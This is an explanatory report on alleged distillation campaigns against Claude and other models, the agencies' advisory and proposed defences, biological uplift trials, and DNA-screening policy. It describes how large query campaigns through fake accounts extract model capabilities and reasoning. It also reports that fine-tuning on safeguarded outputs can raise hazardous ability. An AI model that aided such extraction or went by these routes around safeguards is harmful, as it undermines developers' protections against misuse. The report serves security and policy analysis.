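In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

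In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). That month it accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude (ClawBeat, 2026, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*).

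| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for use in training its own models |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A new model's advantages can therefore start to leak within a day of its public release.

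Anthropic says it traced each of the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account records and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its claim. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI and Google disclosed similar activity at about the same time. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models. The similar reports from three companies make the accusations somewhat more credible, though all three compete with the firms they accuse.

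None of the three Chinese companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that much of the public reaction was mocking, because Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement doesn't change how much of Claude's ability its outputs gave away, though it may affect who deserves sympathy.

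### The agencies' advisory

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI backed the accusation in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development.

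The agencies also write that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference and that the agencies offer no direct evidence that the state ordered or coordinated the campaigns.

The dates in the DeepSeek section are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train "R1 and V3". But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out later. Two of them, GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), were released after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for several updates, including V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 in December, so the agencies probably mean to include those updates, but they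 don't say so.

The agencies also say DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report said the figure covered only the final training run, so it was never the full cost. But most of the distillation on the agencies' list can't explain what is missing, because the figure is for the original V3, and at most three of the 12 models were available in time to help train it.

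The agencies' Moonshot list mixes permitted use with violations. It includes gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, whose licence doesn't forbid training on its outputs. The agencies' strongest recent example may be Z.AI, which had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026).

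None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese firms for it, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

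### How much distillation explains

The volumes look small compared with the rest of a model's training data. If an average exchange contains 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would come to 150 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 100,000 times as many. Even Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would make up about 1% of a training set that size.

A small amount of data can still have a large effect. Distilled answers are most useful in the last stages of training, when developers teach a model to reason, write software and use tools. These stages use far less text than the earlier ones, in which the model learns language and facts. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a grade of only a few tokens can guide training.

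Moonshot's case shows how hard it is to establish from public facts whether one model was distilled from another. In July, White House officials accused the company of distilling Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts replied that the officials had given no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

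Xian's reply is only partly convincing. His dates make it very unlikely that Fable 5 contributed to most of K3's training. But Fable 5 first came out on 9 June and was available for about three days before Anthropic withdrew it, so Moonshot had a little longer than he implied. Fine-tuning a nearly finished model also takes much less time than training one from scratch.

Only selected defenders could use Mythos Preview, so a rival would have found it hard to train a model on its outputs. Yet about five months later, the open model GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete cyberattacks. This is weak evidence that a developer can reach that level without another model's outputs, because GLM-5.3's developer could have trained on those of publicly available models, including GPT-5.5. It does suggest that withholding one model's outputs won't keep competitors from reaching a similar level of hacking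 skill.

Just Security argues for sanctions, which gives it a reason to stress the damage, but it accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a distillation campaign yields. The gain depends on the ability in question and on how well the distiller uses the data. Distillation probably helped these companies, especially with coding and multi-step tasks, but nobody has shown that it was the main reason for their success.

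### What distillation leaves behind

A thief who copies a weights file gets the same model, including abilities that nobody has tested. Distillation instead produces a different set of weights, trained only on the original model's answers to the questions people chose to ask it.

The distiller also needs an already capable student model and the computing power to train it, while a thief who has the finished weights needs only enough chips to run them. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so limits on chip exports would restrict it. The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites.

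Answers reveal less than the weights do, partly because developers usually hide a model's full reasoning and show users only the conclusion or a summary. Several of the accused companies allegedly tried to extract the reasoning, which suggests that they found the answers less useful without it.

The student often ends up weaker than the teacher. A White House memo of April 2026 said that foreign companies could not reproduce the full ability of American models but could sell similar ones more cheaply, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Training on another model's answers can even make a student worse than it was before. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, students that lost ability this way usually recovered it quickly after further training on ordinary chat answers they had produced earlier.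 They had probably picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning rather than lost the underlying skill. The teacher in all these experiments was a small Llama model, so a student that learns from a much stronger teacher may fare better.

Distillation is in one respect harder to prevent than theft, because much less data has to leave the building. At 1,000 tokens per exchange and four bytes per token, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure come to 64 gigabytes. Sending that through a link limited to ten kilobytes per second would take about 74 days, compared with 3.2 years for a one-terabyte weights file. Staff at a closed research facility would notice if one user took up the whole link for 74 days, but a public service has no such bandwidth limit, and its ordinary traffic hides the extra questions.

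Companies that can already train a strong model benefit most from distillation. The main biosecurity danger is that one of them publishes the resulting weights, which would let people who could never have run a distillation campaign download the model.

### Whether biological ability and safeguards pass over

Anthropic and the agencies say the companies wanted abilities including coding, mathematics, legal work, customer service and creative writing, but they do not mention biology. This is mildly reassuring and not surprising, since the companies want products to sell. Also, when Moonshot was allegedly collecting answers from Fable 5, Anthropic's filters were sending almost all biology questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a student model trained on the answers would have learned most of its biology from Opus 4.8.

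Biological ability might still pass to a student model indirectly. A student that gets better at working through long problems may also make better use of the biology it has already learned from textbooks and papers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on answers that a frontier model's safeguards permit can increase its hazardous ability in chemistry. Biology may differ, but given this finding, a developer can't treat a low rate of hazardous answers as proof that hazardous ability stays within the original model.

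A student model mostly doesn't inherit the safeguards of the model it learns from. Classifiers, identity checks and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so the student can't acquire them from answers. It could learn to refuse some requests if its training data contained refusals, but a company that pays for answers wants useful ones. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep its protections, and Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's safety training.

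The student's developer can add its own safeguards. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from topics that China censors. Such a company could also teach a model to avoid dangerous virology. Few developers seem to have done so thoroughly, given how many dangerous questions open models answered in SecureBio's test. Those answers reflect developers' choices as much as distillation.

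### What the defences cost honest users

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three measures to American developers:

- detecting suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use as much as they can
- subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive
- sharing intelligence with other developers, cloud companies and resellers

Request volume alone is a poor guide to who is distilling. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night. No person would keep up that rate, but an honest company's software easily could. Anthropic therefore looks for coordinated patterns across many accounts. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because distillers often posed as them, and these checks also burden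 honest students and small firms.

Altering answers is the most contentious of the three. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest giving suspects shallower reasoning, or a correct answer reached by a different route, without telling them. A distiller who knew about the change could avoid it. The agencies want developers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators, but a customer flagged by mistake would never find out. The Next Web objects that every false alarm means a customer gets worse answers without proof of wrongdoing.

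False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a service has a million heavy users, 3,500 of them distilling, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 3,150 distillers and 10,000 honest customers, so about three-quarters of the people getting worse answers would be honest customers.

The agencies also report that distillers run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Most customers don't, so secretly weakened answers might fool honest users more reliably than distillers. Anthropic has already faced criticism for weakening Fable 5's answers to AI researchers without telling them. It says it is developing countermeasures that would make answers less useful for training without making them worse for legitimate customers, which would be much better if they work.

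Sharing intelligence does the least harm to the quality of answers, but it requires companies to give competitors information about their customers. SecureWorld notes that the companies have no established way to do this, and that the agencies don't specify who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would have.

Just Security doubts that any private defence will be enough, because distillers replace banned accounts within hours and face no real penalty. It proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on a trade blacklist and adding financial sanctions if they continue. Sanctions might discourage the next campaign, but they would not remove the models these companies have already published from circulation.

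Vetting offers more protection for biology than for coding, because the developer can limit the strongest biological answers to a small group and watch that group for bulk collection. But because vetted users receive answers that the public filter would block, their stored conversations would be unusually valuable to anyone trying to distill the model, so the institutions that hold those conversations need to guard them closely.

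### Ideas that people carry out

In 2024, RAND recommended protecting weights partly because nobody can memorise them. Its July 2026 report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. People can memorise these insights, which may fit in a few lines of code, and can pass them on in a brief conversation or pick them up from a glance at a screen.

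The RAND team counts 44 ways to attack insights, compared with RAND's 38 for weights. Its five proposed insight security levels (ISLs), like the levels for weights, depend on how capable the attacker is. The main principle is compartmentalisation, meaning each person learns only the parts they need and few people or systems hold a complete insight.

ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets, controls on insiders and separated networks. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

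These restrictions would hinder research far more than the equivalent ones for weights. Most researchers can work without touching a weights file, but they use insights constantly, and much of their progress comes from combining one another's ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights are worth restricting. People also take insights with them when they change jobs, and California, where several of the leading American developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor.

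Laboratories have never contained this kind of knowledge either. A virologist who leaves a BSL-4 laboratory loses access to the virus but keeps the expertise. An AI insight is less directly dangerous, because it helps only people with the computing power to train a model. It would add to the risk of biological misuse mainly by helping rival developers, including those who publish their weights, catch up sooner.

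### How to measure the leak

Since June 2026, Fable's filters have kept the public from using it for most professional biology, but not for ordinary programming. If distillation is what keeps open models close to the frontier, they should now be falling further behind in biology than in coding. A similar lag in both would point to other causes, such as published research and the developers' own work. Comparing the lags in existing models would be easy but imperfect, because good biological data is scarcer, which could also widen the gap in biology.

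A controlled experiment would give a firmer answer. A developer, or a government evaluator working with one, would train two copies of the same student model. The first would learn from the teacher's answers, with all the public safeguards switched on, and the second from an equal number of the student's own answers. The leak is the share of the score gap between the second copy and the teacher that the first copy closes. If the second copy scored 40 on a private test, the teacher 70 and the first copy 55, half of the teacher's advantage would have leaked.

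The team would repeat this with 100,000 exchanges, then 1 million, 10 million and 100 million, to find out whether a campaign as small as DeepSeek's could matter. It would test coding, general reasoning and biology separately, using harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, and keep the trained student models in a secure facility.

If the student caught up in coding but hardly improved in biology, developers could keep selling answers with some confidence in their filters. If it improved about equally in both, screening biology questions would not be enough, and developers would have to limit how many answers anyone could get on any subject.

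## Whether escaped knowledge is dangerous without a laboratory

The *Brucella* leak in Lanzhou infected more than 10,000 people through no action of their own. A copied weights file or a paragraph of virology can't infect anyone. Someone who has either must still obtain materials and equipment and do laboratory work that often fails even for professionals. For biological risks, this is the best reason to worry less about an escaped model than about an escaped virus.

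### Why skill has been a barrier

Much of what a biologist knows is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. It includes how to recognise unhealthy cells by eye and how to keep a sample free of contamination for weeks. Living material also reacts to small changes in its surroundings, so a written method that works in one laboratory may fail in another.

Groups with far more than written instructions have failed to make biological weapons. Sørensen describes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money, laboratories and members with science degrees, but the six or more biological attacks it attempted between 1990 and 1995 all failed. Islamic State at its peak had hundreds of people and more than $10 million a year for chemical and biological weapons. It carried out dozens of chemical attacks but,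 as far as anyone has documented, never had a usable biological weapon.

Sørensen argues that neither group lacked information. But two groups are a small sample, and neither had an AI tutor. Unlike a textbook, a language model can suggest what went wrong from a photograph of dying cells.

Models do very well on written troubleshooting tests. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Models also help novices a great deal with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study in which ten people without a scientific background answered biology questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Participants with access to models were about four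 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

### The Active Site trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), mostly from the research organisation Active Site, tested whether this help extends to laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but one had AI tools blocked while the other could use the leading language models. Both worked in a BSL-2 laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

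The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure genetic material. Staff taught them laboratory safety and gave both groups four hours of training on using language models, but offered no technical help. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

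| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (cells, DNA assembly, virus) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | Not significant |
| Kept cells alive, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | Just short of significant |
| Kept cells alive, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | Significant |

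The models made no detectable difference to the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The team therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that someone with a language model is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The group with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and those who kept their cells alive did so about six days sooner.

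Both the group that used AI models and the group that didn't named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. People who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive. Between weeks two and eight, the model users came to see the models as less helpful, while the other group grew more convinced that models would have helped.

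The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous process. They also had no reason to hide what they were doing.

A 1.4-fold gain at each step could in principle compound. If an AI model multiplied the chance of success at each of five independent steps by 1.4, the chance of completing all five would rise by a factor of 1.4^5, or about 5.4. The trial gives no sign that this happens, because the estimated gain for completing all three core tasks, from the same statistical model, was only about 1.3.

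### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The trial's models had their safety classifiers switched off, so in that respect they resembled escaped weights, but they are now old. Participants could use Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and several OpenAI models including o3, with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 added partway through. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has released Opus 5.5 and the Fable models. Open models trail closed ones by months, so people can probably now download models better than any in the trial.

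How much this matters depends on why the novices failed. A better model could help a great deal if they failed because of bad advice, but might not help much if they lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) investigated this for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

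They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them. In their last attempts, only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

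If a better model had given correct advice to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even at that rate, more than half of the 60 would have failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems likely for steps that depend on information, but the trial provides little evidence of how much a 2026 model would help with the other steps.

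### How far newer models have come

Recent tests suggest that models still do worse at laboratory work than on exam questions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, each cut off just before the laboratory decided what to do next. Biologists had checked every task. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria for the right decision. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Tests with one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge, so a skilled user might get much more out of them than a novice.

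OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks, such as interpreting ambiguous images and failed experiments. It reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

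Automation could reduce the manual skill needed for laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may increasingly run whole projects, from planning through automated laboratory work to analysing the results and trying again. Someone using such a system would still have to own the equipment or persuade a company, which can check its customers, to do the work.

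### People who already have the skill

The need for skill does not stop people who already have it. The Danish assessment that Sørensen draws on is the first update since 2020 from the Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness at Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's public health institute. By her account, the centre thinks chatbots make so many errors that only someone who already knows the subject can check their answers. It expects chatbots to be of little use for some time to people without training and experience with dangerous biological material.

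The centre thinks AI helps competent people mainly when it is built into specialised research tools that predict what a genetic change will do. It estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a virology doctorate that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses. Almost none of them would want to hurt anyone, but the centre concludes that risk increasingly depends on intention rather than on technology and access.

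The centre's view of novices is consistent with the results of the Active Site trial, but the two studies that Sørensen says it cites are older still. In 2023, students at MIT obtained worrying information from a chatbot within an hour. In 2024, RAND had teams plan imaginary attacks with and without a language model and found the plans equally viable. Neither study involved laboratory work, and neither provides much evidence about current models.

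As far as the public record shows, nobody has published an equally large laboratory trial with trained biologists. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that measuring uplift to novices is the wrong test for the worst risks, because uplift to experts matters more and comes first. Novices are still worth studying because there are so many more of them, but a reassuring result about them isn't evidence that a model would fail to help a disaffected virologist.

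### Pathogens are partly information too

Laboratories can also lose control of a pathogen without losing a sample, because researchers can synthesize some viruses from their genomes. Scientists have published the genomes of many dangerous viruses, and anyone can copy them as easily as a weights file. Researchers announced the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, and a paper published in 2018 reported the synthesis of horsepox virus.

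Models and pathogens are more alike than they first appear, because the dangerous information about some viruses is already public, and only the work of turning it into a physical virus can still be controlled. An escaped model would make that work somewhat easier, but someone would still have to do it.

After the poliovirus announcement, private groups acted before governments to prevent misuse of gene synthesis, and by the mid-2000s they had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Denmark has gone further in law. Sørensen writes that its biosecurity rules cover certain kinds of knowledge and skill as well as materials, so a researcher who develops a technique that could be misused must ask the authorities whether it needs a licence. The American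 select-agent rules have no such provision.

### Screening orders for DNA

Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA before filling them. A supplier compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Like vaccines, screening does not depend on which AI model, if any, the customer used.

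In the United States, the 2024 framework required researchers with federal life-science funding to use suppliers that screened their orders. In May 2025 the White House ordered agencies to revise or replace it, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government page, records. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, some 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains what it changes:

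- Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.
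- NIST will test suppliers and their software, where the old framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy covers only people who take federal money, which is its biggest gap. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a future administration could revise the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays further criticisms from *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder but finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies only in the United States and doesn't cover machines already in use, and that synthesis is not the only way to alter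 a pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

Screening software also has to keep up with AI. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft's Eric Horvitz reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins in ways that the software missed, Sørensen writes. Before publishing, the team gave the software's makers time to prepare fixes.

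Congress could close the funding gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January. A House bill followed in August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and cover every supplier that sells in the American market. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

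Such a law has unusually broad support. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed one, partly because they now compete with firms that skip the checks. In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). *AI and biotechnology* (2026), from Germany's parliamentary technology office, TAB, discusses mandatory checks but stresses how uncertain the risks are. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. It suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

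Even good screening would leave gaps. Monrad and colleagues (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep buyers from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. A buyer who has to guess risks being reported to the FBI with each attempt, unlike someone questioning a downloaded model at home.

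### Signs that the barrier is falling

The most direct test would be a larger version of the Active Site trial with current models. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They would also need a group of trained biologists and a harmless project that participants carry through from choosing materials to the finished product. Repeating the trial each year with the same tasks would show how the results change over time.

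Researchers could agree before a trial what result would be alarming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would correspond to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But forecasters had expected 27% of the model users in the 2025 trial to complete the core tasks, and only 5.2% did, so their outbreak estimate is a rough guide at best.

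Warnings could also come from outside such trials. Evaluators could measure how much of a harmless project an agent can complete in an automated laboratory without human help. Suppliers could report whether dangerous orders from people with no scientific background are increasing. If novices began to succeed about as often as trained biologists, or agents could finish the work without human help, the need for a laboratory would no longer be a good reason to worry less about escaped weights.
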